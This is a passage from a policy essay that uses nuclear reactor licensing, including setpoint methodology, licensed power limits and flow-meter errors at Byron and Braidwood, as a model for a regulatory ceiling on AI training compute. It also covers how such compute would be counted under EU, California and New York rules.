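| 2,735 | Safety limit |

Operators can move the normal pressure setting anywhere from 1,700 to 2,500 psig, and the pressure at which the sprays start moves with it. The trip stays at 2,385 psig because isolation devices separate the protection circuits from the control circuits. It acts when two of four sensors read above that pressure, and the operator cannot block it. A compute facility would need the same separation between the software that schedules a developer's jobs and the device that stops a run at the ceiling.

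Sensors drift and misread, so a plant must set its trip lower than the value in the accident analysis. Reagan, Tuley and colleagues (2000), in *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems*, worked out the gap for Unit 2 of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. They combined independent errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, then added any bias that always pushes the reading in one direction:

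total error = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) + bias

If three independent errors were 10, 8 and 6 psi, with no bias, the total would be about 14 psi, the square root of the sum of their squares, rather than the 24 psi given by simple addition. The engineers added errors that depend on one another, such as a sensor's drift and the inaccuracy of the gauge that measures the drift, before squaring them. They aimed for a total that would cover the real error with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence.

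The Beaver Valley analysis assumed a trip at 2,405 psig. The engineers proposed setting it at 2,375 psig, which left 30 psi for error. They allowed 4 psi for calibration, which made 2,379 psig the highest acceptable setting, and treated that as the limiting safety system setting under section 50.36. The safety limit is 330 psi above the assumed trip pressure, which leaves room for pressure to keep rising briefly after the trip.

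All of this holds only if the plant starts from the conditions that the analysts assumed, and LCOs keep it there. LCO 3.4.1 covers pressure, temperature and coolant flow. Its pressure limit is a minimum because water boils more easily at low pressure, and a film of steam can form on the fuel tubes, which then overheat and weaken. A low-pressure alarm warns operators that the plant may have left the permitted range. For reactor power, the analysts add an allowance to the starting value. The allowance is 2 percent in one later design, according to an NRC safety evaluation.

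The analysis also shapes the required response when pressure exceeds the safety limit. A reactor in Mode 1 or 2 must be back under the limit and in hot standby within 1 hour. In Modes 3 to 5, the operator has 5 minutes to bring the pressure down, because a cooler vessel is more brittle. The NRC bases state that the operator need not cool the plant further, since cooling would put more stress on the steel.

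### The four criteria for an LCO

10 CFR 50.36(c)(2)(ii) lists four criteria, and an item that meets any of them must have an LCO. The table paraphrases the criteria and gives an example of each.

| Criterion | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installed instruments that detect, and show in the control room, a significant degradation of the coolant pressure boundary | Leak detectors |
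| 2 | A process variable, design feature or operating restriction that is a starting condition of an accident analysis | The minimum pressure in LCO 3.4.1 |
| 3 | Equipment on the primary success path that acts to mitigate an analyzed accident | The high-pressure trip and the safety valves |
| 4 | Equipment that matters to public safety, judging by past operation or by a numerical estimate of accident risks | The controls for shutting down from outside the control room |

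Criteria 2 and 3 apply only to accidents that involve the failure of a barrier or challenge its integrity. Applying them requires a finished accident analysis, because the analysis determines which conditions and equipment they cover. The pressurizer sprays, for instance, have no LCO because the overpressure analysis does not rely on them.

An AI regulator without such an analysis could still use something like Criterion 4. If incident reports showed that a monitoring tool had repeatedly caught serious misuse, the regulator could require it on that record alone. A compute ceiling, however, would have to qualify under Criterion 2, as an operating restriction that some accident analysis assumes.

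### How values change without a license amendment

Operators replace part of a reactor's fuel every 18 to 24 months, and each new core behaves slightly differently. Since 1988 the NRC has let plants move the affected numbers out of the license and into a core operating limits report. For example, LCO 3.1.1 in the NRC template requires shutdown margin (how far below a chain reaction the core would be after shutdown) to be within the limits in the report, without giving a value itself.

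The license still controls how the licensee calculates those numbers. It lists the methods the NRC has approved, and the results must satisfy every limit in the safety analysis. The licensee runs the calculation before each fuel cycle and sends the NRC the report, but does not wait for approval of the new values. For one property, how the core's reactivity responds to water temperature, the template also puts a maximum in the license itself, so the licensee can change the value in the report only within that bound.

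Some limits tighten as the reactor or its fuel ages. Neutrons gradually make the vessel's steel more brittle, so a separate report sets pressure and temperature limits for each period of exposure. Another limit, on the temperature at the center of the fuel, is written as a formula, so it tightens without a license amendment. The template's illustrative maximum is 5,080°F, and it falls by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy produced per metric ton of uranium. At 30,000 megawatt-days per metric ton, the limit is 4,906°F.

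Lowering a reactor's limit as its fuel loses heat tolerance looks like a useful model for AI, where a compute limit would also need to fall over time. But the rate of that loss is a measured property of the fuel.

### The barrier, the variable and the accident in AI

AI facilities do have barriers. Security around stored weights separates a model from thieves, and monitoring and refusal training separate a deployed model from malicious users. A training-compute ceiling limits how dangerous the model behind these barriers can become, much as the inventory limits in Part 53 restrict how much radioactive material a plant may hold. It does not directly protect the barriers themselves.

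In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the main reason for limiting the hazard itself. He regards preventing the training of a dangerous model as far easier than containing one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the most common type of AI accelerator, but a few GPUs can run it. The weights of leading open models come to about one terabyte, which is easy to copy, so a government could hardly verify that a developer had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Barnett describes an international regime that would prohibit training above a compute threshold but permit the use of existing models.

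The analyzed accident is harder to supply for a compute ceiling. Suppose it is the theft of a model that can help someone design a pathogen. To derive a ceiling from it, an analyst would have to know how capability depends on training compute, how much a given capability would help the thief, and how likely the security is to fail. A reactor analyst can calculate peak pressure from the starting conditions, the valve sizes and well-tested equations, but no comparable calculation connects FLOP to harm.

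There is a partial one for capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits this model:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's estimated capability across many benchmarks and F is its training compute. The slope *k* is the gain from extra compute, which the researchers estimate within families of models that share a training recipe. The term *b* captures how good the recipe is, and its rise over time gives the rate of algorithmic progress. If a regulator knew the capability C* at which models become dangerous, it could solve for the compute that reaches it:

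log F* = (C* − b) / k

As recipes improve, *b* rises and F* falls. This is roughly the curve that a ceiling would need, but nobody has established a value of C*, and a benchmark score does not measure harm. The main estimate also leaves out distilled models (smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones), which are among the most likely to stay below a ceiling.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

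Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for using training compute as a regulatory measure in 2024. Training compute correlates with capability, and a developer can calculate it from the plan for a training run before it starts. Outsiders can also verify it, which is difficult for most other properties of a model. But Heim and Koessler recommended it as an initial filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny, and warned against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

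If a compute threshold wrongly caught a harmless model, a reporting rule would only require some paperwork from its developer, but a license limit would block the model. Evidence that is good enough for a reporting rule may therefore be too weak for a license limit.

Sara Hooker, also writing in 2024, doubted that compute was good enough even for a threshold. She called its relationship to risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts. Later work has mostly filled in the details of how a capable model can stay under a limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes four techniques from Pistillo and Villalobos:

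- fine-tuning a smaller model that somebody has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- spending more compute than usual when the model runs

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could download an open model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and adapt it with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether that breaches the ceiling depends on whether the counting rule includes the compute used for the original training.

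Inference compute, which is spent when a model runs, is a larger problem because a rule that counts training compute does not cover it. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer, or by producing many answers and choosing the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of training to inference compute of about 1 to 4, at which a training count would cover only a fifth of the total, and recommends including inference in any measure of performance. *Beyond Training* found that no existing regime attaches obligations to inference. Barnett points out that inference on a dangerous scale may need large clusters, which his regime would already monitor. That would favor licensing facilities, since a licensed facility's records could cover both training and inference.

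Narrow models are the remaining difficulty, because a model trained only on biological sequences can be dangerous at a scale far below that of a general chatbot. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, dealt with this by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on such data, a thousandth of the general threshold. A license could also set a separate limit for these models, but the regulator would then need an accident analysis for each type of model.

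Compute is still useful as a license variable because it is the only candidate that a device could count during a run and use to trigger an automatic stop. The evidence supports it as a rough limit on scale, valid for a short time and only for a known training recipe.

### How quickly a ceiling erodes

Suppose a dangerous capability takes F₀ of training compute today, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it is

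F(t) = F₀ / rᵗ

If F₀ is 10²⁶ FLOP and *r* is 3, the requirement after two years is 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Barnett puts published estimates of *r* between 3 and 60, so this example uses the lowest one. The table covers both ends of that range and their geometric mean. Its last column uses the accelerators from the earlier example, where 100,000 of them complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

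| Fall per year | FLOP needed after 1 year | FLOP needed after 2 years | Accelerators for a 29-day run after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 13.4-fold | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²³ | 560 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 28 |

After two years, the capability still needs a large data center in the top row but only 28 accelerators in the bottom row. No plausible license for large facilities would cover a cluster that small. A regulator who can't tell which row is right can't say how long the license will be useful. Barnett says that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if algorithmic progress continued unabated.

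Algorithmic progress makes a compute ceiling less effective over time. Restricting compute may slow that progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). But a limit on the training compute of any one model would still let a developer run thousands of smaller experiments. Barnett's regime therefore restricts some research too, which goes well beyond what a facility license could do.

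### A draft modeled on the core operating limits report

If a compute ceiling has to be lowered over time but the schedule is uncertain, the license could specify the method for calculating the ceiling, and a periodic report could set its value. The following text is hypothetical, and the numbers in brackets are placeholders.

> The training compute of any one model shall not exceed the value in the current compute limits report and shall never exceed [10²⁶] FLOP. The licensee shall calculate that value by a method the regulator has approved, with allowances for estimation error and for algorithmic progress until the report expires. A report expires after [6] months, and no run above [10²⁴] FLOP may start without a current report. A licensee that learns of a training method more efficient than the report assumes shall recalculate the value within [7] days.

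The approved method might look like this:

ceiling = F* / (u × rᵀ)

F* is the best estimate of the compute at which the danger begins, *u* is an allowance for error in that estimate, and *T* is the life of the report in years. If F* is 10²⁶ FLOP and *u* is 3, the ceiling for a two-year report is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if progress is threefold a year and 9.3 × 10²¹ if it is sixtyfold, a difference of a factor of 400. For a six-month report, the two ceilings are 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 4.3 × 10²⁴, which differ by a factor of about 4.5. A shorter report life therefore removes much of the need for better forecasts of progress.

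One problem with the draft is that a run might start a day before its report expires and continue for a month under a lower ceiling. The license could apply the old ceiling to any run that finishes within a fixed period, but developers would then rush to start runs just before each expiry.

A harder case is a developer that discovers a much more efficient method and keeps it secret. The draft requires the developer to recalculate its ceiling, which would lower the ceiling and reveal the discovery to the regulator. Reactor licensees also hold the data behind their limits, but NRC inspectors can check a core calculation against how the core behaves in operation. An AI regulator would need access to research records to find a concealed improvement.

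The draft also has no effect on existing models. If a developer trained a model last year with more compute than this year's ceiling allows, lowering the ceiling does not remove the model or its copies.

Finally, the formula is only as good as F*, and no regulator has approved a method for estimating it.

### Other triggers

Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026 (Secure AI Act, S.5061) uses capability rather than compute as its trigger. It would cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the tests and periodically reassess them, according to King & Spalding. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA)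 a covered model's weights and supporting software at least 21 days before releasing it commercially.

A capability trigger is based directly on what makes a model dangerous, so algorithmic progress does not weaken it the way it weakens a compute ceiling. The words "could be modified" would also cover a model that becomes dangerous after a little fine-tuning. But a model has to exist before anyone can test it, and by the time a finished model fails, its weights already exist and may be stolen. A facility license could require tests on partly trained versions during a run, with a required action to pause the run if a version fails. The compute count would then determine when each test is due.

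| Trigger | When a regulator can know the value | How it drifts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Grows lenient as algorithms improve | Distilled, fine-tuned and narrow models; heavy inference |
| Capability | During or after the run | Tests go out of date | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Cost of compute | Before the run, roughly | Grows lenient as algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper | The same models as training compute |
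| Developer revenue | From annual accounts | Follows the developer's business | Dangerous models from small or new developers |

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A cost threshold helps to spare small developers, but a cost ceiling would permit more capable models as computing prices fall and algorithms improve. If the price of computing halves, the same budget buys twice as many FLOP. Cost is also easy to dispute when a company trains on its own chips or gets a discount from a cloud provider that has invested in it.

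A regulator can use revenue to judge who can afford to comply, as California's present law does, but revenue has little to do with what happens in a data center. A company with no sales could rent a licensed facility and train the most dangerous model there.

Another bill in Warner's package, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would impose disclosure duties on data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they do AI work. Regulators could use a similar power threshold to decide who needs a compute license. The bill's tax provisions contain an ambiguity that a license should avoid. They cover facilities of which at least 20 percent is "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence", but King & Spalding notes that the bill does not define how to calculate the 20 percent. It could be a share of floor space, power or chip-hours, and a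 facility might qualify on one measure but not another.

### Whether a safety case could be the safety analysis

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It's the closest thing AI developers have to a reactor's safety analysis. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The developer identifies ways the model could cause harm, derives test tasks from them, and argues from the results that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

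The parallel with reactors is fairly close at the start, since the list of ways to cause harm resembles a list of analyzed accidents, but it weakens at the testing stage. Poor test results show that a model lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard enough to draw it out, and only for the tools and methods of the time. A safety case of this kind also covers one existing model, while a compute ceiling needs a claim about every model that anyone at the facility might train below it.

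Safety cases fit some other license conditions better. If a developer's argument depends on a monitoring system that catches attempts at misuse, that system is on the primary success path and would need an LCO under an AI version of Criterion 3. If the argument assumes a limit on how many employees can access the weights, that limit is an assumed starting condition, as in Criterion 2. A regulator could go through an accepted safety case line by line and turn each assumption into a condition that an inspector can check.

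So far regulators accept much less than that. No state frontier-AI law makes a license depend on a safety case. Under the Secure AI Act, the NSA would test models and share guidance, but developers could release a model without approval and without fixing what the tests found. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers who sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report justifying why each covered model's risks are acceptable, and they must allow a safety margin.

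Companies have used safety cases internally. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required one before general release of any model that had reached certain capability levels, and a company body decided whether the case was adequate. This is some evidence that developers can produce safety cases. But the company judged its own case, so we learn little about whether the arguments would pass the kind of review the NRC gives a reactor applicant.

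### Judgment in early reactor limits

A defender of compute ceilings could reply that reactor regulators also started with imperfect science, setting cautious limits by judgment and refining them later, and that an AI regulator could do the same.

The history partly supports this. The 110 percent in the pressure limit is a round number from an engineering code. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission published a method for deciding how far reactors should be from towns, which simply assumed that an accident would release all of the core's noble gases and half of its iodine and similar elements into the containment building. The current NRC template lists that document as one permitted source of dose factors. The commission's 1973 rules for emergency cooling required analysts to assume 20 percent more leftover heat in the fuel than the industry standard predicted.

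Regulators later relaxed some of these margins because experiments and better instruments showed that they were larger than necessary. In 1988 the NRC began to accept realistic calculations of emergency cooling if analysts accounted for the uncertainty. In 2000 it let plants assume an error of less than 2 percent in measuring power if they could justify it, and many plants with more accurate flow meters then raised their output slightly.

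But even the early judgments concerned quantities in an existing analysis. The 1968 rule could fall back on the whole safety analysis report only because plants already had one. Engineers disagreed about how much heat or radioactive material to assume, but they knew whether a higher or lower figure was more cautious, and they could test the parts. For example, they could pressurize a vessel to 125 percent of its design pressure with no fuel inside, so a failure would release nothing radioactive.

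For compute, the cautious direction is also clear, since a lower ceiling is generally safer. A regulator could choose a ceiling by judgment today, but checking it afterwards would be difficult, because nobody can test a model above the ceiling without first training it, and the trained model is the hazard. Researchers can extrapolate from smaller models trained with the same recipe, but those results become less useful when the recipe changes. A ceiling set by judgment would therefore need a short expiry date and a regulator with the authority to lower it. Developers could reasonably complain that no experiment could show it was too strict.

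## Stating and measuring a ceiling on training compute

A reactor license sets a ceiling on the core's power. Peach Bottom Unit 2, a boiling-water reactor in Pennsylvania, may operate at "steady state reactor core power levels not in excess of 4016 megawatts thermal". Thermal power is the heat the core produces, roughly a third of which becomes electricity. The NRC set this limit in a license amendment sent to the operator with *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (Ennis, 2017).

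This limit is a separate license condition, stated in the paragraph before the one that incorporates the technical specifications. The specifications define "rated thermal power" as the same 4,016 megawatts and state many other limits as percentages of it. For example, several limits on the fuel apply only at 22.6 percent of rated power or more. When the NRC raised the ceiling from 3,951 megawatts, it had to replace 19 pages of Unit 2's specifications.

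No automatic device enforces the ceiling. The reactor's high-neutron-flux trip may be set as high as 119.7 percent of rated power, or about 4,800 megawatts, so a plant could run a few percent over its licensed power indefinitely without tripping. Operators have to keep the plant below the ceiling by monitoring a calculated power level, and they depend on that calculation being right.

### How a plant measures its power

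No instrument reads a reactor's heat output directly. Operators calculate it from a heat balance, which compares the energy in the water entering the steam system with the energy in the steam leaving it. In simplified form:

power = feedwater flow × (energy per kilogram of steam − energy per kilogram of feedwater)

At Peach Bottom each kilogram of water absorbs roughly 1.95 megajoules, so 4,016 megawatts corresponds to about 2,060 kilograms per second. The full calculation has smaller terms for pumps and heat losses, but its accuracy depends mostly on the flow measurement. If the flow meter reads 1.5 percent low, the calculated power will be about 60 megawatts too low.

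Neutron detectors in the core measure reactor power continuously, but they drift as the fuel burns, so operators recalibrate them against the heat balance. A surveillance requirement at Peach Bottom limits the difference between the two measurements to 2 percent of rated power.

Older plants measured flow with a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe in which the pressure drop rises with the square of the water's speed. Deposits in the narrow section tend to make the meter read high, so operators unknowingly run the plant slightly below its limit. Ultrasonic meters, which avoid this problem, time pulses of sound traveling with and against the flow and calculate the water's speed from the difference.

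A plant with a better meter can reduce the usual 2 percent allowance for error in measured power and apply to raise its power limit by the difference. Peach Bottom's meters have an uncertainty of 0.34 percent, so its operator asked for an increase of 2.00 − 0.34 = 1.66 percent. That would have raised the limit to 4,016.6 megawatts, which the operator rounded down.

The higher limit lasts only as long as the meters work. If they degrade and the operator can't fix them within 72 hours, the plant must reduce power, as the NRC evaluation that Ennis enclosed explains:

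| State of the three flow meters | Uncertainty | Maximum power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| All fully working | 0.34% | 4,016 |
| One or more has lost a sound path or a set of paths | 0.5% | 4,010 |
| Any meter has failed | 2.0% | 3,951 |

Increasing each maximum by its uncertainty gives about 4,030 megawatts, the power at which analysts had already studied the main accidents. Because the analyzed power stays the same, a less accurate instrument lowers the permitted reading. A compute license could use almost the same arrangement.

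### Brief excursions above the limit

Reactor power always fluctuates slightly. NRC's *Licensed Power Limit*, a set of slides for a November 2007 meeting, lists more than twenty ordinary causes, including pump swaps, control rod tests and changes in intake water temperature. To keep power from ever exceeding the limit, an operator would have to run the plant somewhat below it.

In 1980 an NRC memo, usually called the Jordan memo, gave inspectors a working rule that average power over an eight-hour shift must not exceed the licensed level. Within the shift, a plant could run 2 percent over for 15 minutes, 1 percent over for 30 minutes or half a percent over for an hour, but never above 102 percent. These three allowances permit the same amount of extra heat, about 20 megawatt-hours at Peach Bottom's present rating, so the limit on power also included a small limit on accumulated energy.

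The NRC superseded the memo in August 2007. According to the NRC slides, this left plants unsure what counted as compliance, although the slides also call the matter "not a safety issue". The slides recommended that the industry define steady-state operation, normal fluctuation and acceptable averaging. The industry then wrote guidance, which the NRC addressed in a letter of October 8, 2008, according to a draft evaluation attached to Holden (2014), *Braidwood/Byron MUR Package for Proprietary and Factual Error Review*. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* list a revised notice on licensed power limits from February 2009.

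The newer approach depends more on what the operator intends. Operators may not deliberately raise power above the limit, even briefly, though small fluctuations outside their direct control do not count as deliberate. They aim to keep the two-hour average at or below the limit, act promptly if the average exceeds it, and reduce power beforehand if a planned task is likely to raise it.

### Plants that exceeded their limits without knowing it

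In 1999 the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois began using ultrasonic meters to correct their venturis and recover lost output. On August 28, 2003, the vendor told Byron about discrepancies in the readings. In tests, the flow in Unit 1's main feedwater pipe had not matched the readings from its four branches. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2003* (2003) gives first estimates that Byron Unit 1 might have exceeded its limit of 3,586.6 megawatts by about 1.5 percent, and that Byron Unit 2 might have exceeded its own by about 0.6 percent and Braidwood Unit 2 by up to 0.8 percent. The operator reduced power and went back to the uncorrected venturis.

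The meters had been in service for about four years, and the NRC had known of questions about their accuracy since late 2002. The NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) counted 30 US units with the same type of meter. Thirteen used it to support a higher licensed power, and NRC staff had reviewed their uncertainty calculations. The other 17, including Byron and Braidwood, used it only to correct their venturi readings, a use the staff had not specifically reviewed. A correction factor that nobody outside the company had checked can therefore move a plant across a legal limit while every control room display looks normal.

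The problem also arose at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, where the NRC raised the limit from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts on January 16, 2004, based on a similar meter. Westinghouse then warned the operator that the meter might be inaccurate, and on May 14 the NRC put the limit back to 1,500 before the plant had used the increase, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. The NRC later withdrew its approval of the meter for both uses.

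NRC's *RIS 2007-24* (2007) reports that some plants had exceeded their licensed power by up to a few percent since 2002, but that this would only slightly affect the consequences of the accidents staff had reviewed.

Byron later installed ultrasonic meters from another manufacturer, and in 2011 their readings also differed from those of the plant's other instruments. From May to September, the new meters on Unit 1 showed constant power while steam flow, pump flow and several other readings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The operator, the manufacturer and outside consultants investigated until April 2012 without clearly finding the cause. According to the draft NRC evaluation attached to Holden, staff accepted the meters because the difference was smaller than the known uncertainties, and suspected that a chemical added to the water had affected the venturis. Byron had half a dozen independent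 indications to compare, and a compute license would also need more than one.

### Rate, total and inventory

A reactor operator who exceeds the power limit can turn the plant down and be back in compliance within minutes, because power is a rate. Training compute is a running total, so a developer who exceeds the ceiling cannot get back under it. The developer has to act beforehand, which means the ceiling needs a margin and a stopping point below it. But training compute is also much easier to predict than reactor power. A developer can see weeks ahead when a run will reach its ceiling, while a reactor crew may have minutes to respond to a rise in power.

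A license could also limit the rate of computing or the number of installed chips. Reactor law has a counterpart for each.

| Compute limit | Reactor counterpart | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s at the facility | Licensed thermal power | An operator can correct a breach at once | A slower run can still reach any total |
| Total FLOP per model | Quantities of radioactive material released over a period | Closest to the thing that the license is meant to limit | Requires a complete history of the model |
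| Installed chips | Inventory of radioactive material | An inspector can count chips | Newer chips do more work, and runs can span sites |

A rate limit mostly delays large training runs. A facility held to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a quarter of what the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example sustains, could still deliver 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 347 days. President Biden's rescinded executive order had a rate-based reporting threshold, for clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. The threshold was easier to check because it applied to the hardware's capacity rather than its use.

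The rules for routine releases from reactors are closer to a running total. Under section 50.36a of the federal code, which FindLaw reproduces, each plant reports the quantity of every principal radioactive substance it released in the previous 12 months. Releases are expected to stay at small percentages of the dose limits but may rise temporarily in unusual conditions, as long as the plant remains within those limits. If releases significantly exceed the design objectives, the plant's report must cover this specifically, and the NRC may require action.

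An annual allowance of this kind could apply to a whole facility, but it would fit a single model badly. The count of releases resets each year, and a developer could exploit a similar reset by training half a model in December and the other half in January. Fuel burnup, the energy produced per unit mass of fuel, is a better counterpart. It only increases, and it stays with the fuel when the fuel is moved. A model's compute count would similarly have to stay with its weights.

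The inventory limits in section 53.710 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) cover materials that could "individually or collectively" cause a release above the safety criteria. The word "collectively" would be useful in a compute license too, because ten halls of a thousand chips each can work as one cluster.

A chip limit could also spare small facilities from counting FLOP. A chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can do at most about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so a facility with fewer than 9,500 of them could not reach 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The regulator could exempt such a facility from detailed accounting if it did not share training runs with other facilities and started each run from scratch.

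### Two ways to count FLOP

Developers can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware. The design method uses a simple formula for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters, or weights, on every token (a word or piece of a word):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running the model forward takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more, so total training compute is about 6 FLOP times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

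For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the total number of parameters would give a figure 18 times as high.

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

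training compute = chips × peak rate × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak performance that goes into useful work. It is well below 100 percent because chips sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for the main stage of training Llama 3.1.

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds. At full speed they would deliver 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The actual total depends on utilization:

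| Utilization | FLOP after 90 days | Day on which the run reaches 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 116 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 87 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 70 |

A ceiling of 3 × 10²⁶ falls inside this spread. The 90-day run is legal at an average utilization of 38 percent and illegal at 39 percent. An inspector can count the chips and check the dates, but the utilization figure, which decides whether the run is legal, comes from the developer's own software. That figure plays the same role as the correction factor at Byron.

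The developer and the facility operator are often different companies, so a regulator can compare the operator's hardware count with the developer's design count. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies renting out computing power could keep records for regulators. These companies already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, which would probably let them quantify the compute a job consumes. They can't determine more detailed properties, such as what data a model trains on, without the customer's code and data. When one company is both developer and operator, as several of the largest are, the regulator loses the independent check. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to internal use, so that a company can't avoid them by using its own hardware.

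### Why the two counts disagree

Even honest counts of training compute will differ. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. If they recompute everything, the chips do about 8 FLOP per parameter and token instead of 6, a third more, with no effect on the finished model. Hardware faults also raise the count, because after a crash the developer restarts from the last saved version and repeats some of the work. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during one 54-day period of training Llama 3.1. A count based only on elapsed time would include the time lost to each one.

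Reinforcement learning is a bigger source of disagreement. In this stage the model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes 6. If the model produces ten tokens for every one it learns from, the total is 26 FLOP per parameter for each token learned from, more than four times what the standard formula gives. The hardware method can overstate the total if it assumes 40 percent utilization, because chips usually run at much lower utilization while producing text. Both methods become less accurate as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, so a license would need separate counts for each stage.

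An estimate based on chip-hours also depends on number precision, because a typical chip does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit, and the main training stage took about 2.66 million chip-hours. An inspector who multiplied those hours by the 8-bit peak rate and assumed 40 percent utilization would get 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than double the design count. Using the 16-bit peak rate would give 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close to the design count.

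US export controls on AI chips account for number format by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly the same in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, about 989 trillion × 16 or 1,979 trillion × 8. A training ceiling could likewise be set in "bit-operations", which would make it less sensitive to the choice of format. But it would count an 8-bit training run as half as much work as a 16-bit run with the same number of operations, even though the resulting model may be nearly as capable.

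### What existing laws count

The European Union has the most detailed counting rules. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how to count cumulative training compute toward the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the courts. Under them, a developer may use either the design method or the hardware method, provided that it judges the estimate accurate to within 30 percent. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it, so developers have to estimate compute before a large run.

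That margin would be very loose for a ceiling. A developer that reported 3 × 10²⁶ operations could have used 3.9 × 10²⁶, a range that covers the whole upper half of the table above.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. From January 2027 a state agency must review the definition every year and recommend updates.

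| | EU AI Act and guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted, as a method of improving the model | Counted by name |
| Synthetic data (training data that a model generates) | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Failed runs | Apparently outside the count if nothing from them reaches the model | Not mentioned |
| Number precision | Floating-point operations of any precision count equally | Integer operations count as well |

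The European text defines training compute only in floating-point operations, so read literally, it would not count training done with integers. California's wording closes this small gap. The European rule is stronger on synthetic data because it prevents a developer from shifting much of a model's compute into generating its training data and reporting only the final run.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 added a requirement that compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, which has no distillation clause. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a developer who follows California's counting rule should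 be close to satisfying New York's.

None of the three laws settles how to count failed runs in a way that would suit a ceiling. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to limit the finished model. But developers learn from failures, and a run that a developer calls a failed experiment may be an early version of the final model. A license could let developers exclude a run on the condition that they delete its weights and do not reuse its outputs. It could also require them to record this in a log at the time rather than explain it afterwards.

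### Proposals for a hard cap

A few proposals would set a ceiling on training compute rather than a threshold. In a 2023 *Time* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would lower as algorithms improve, but he did not give a number.

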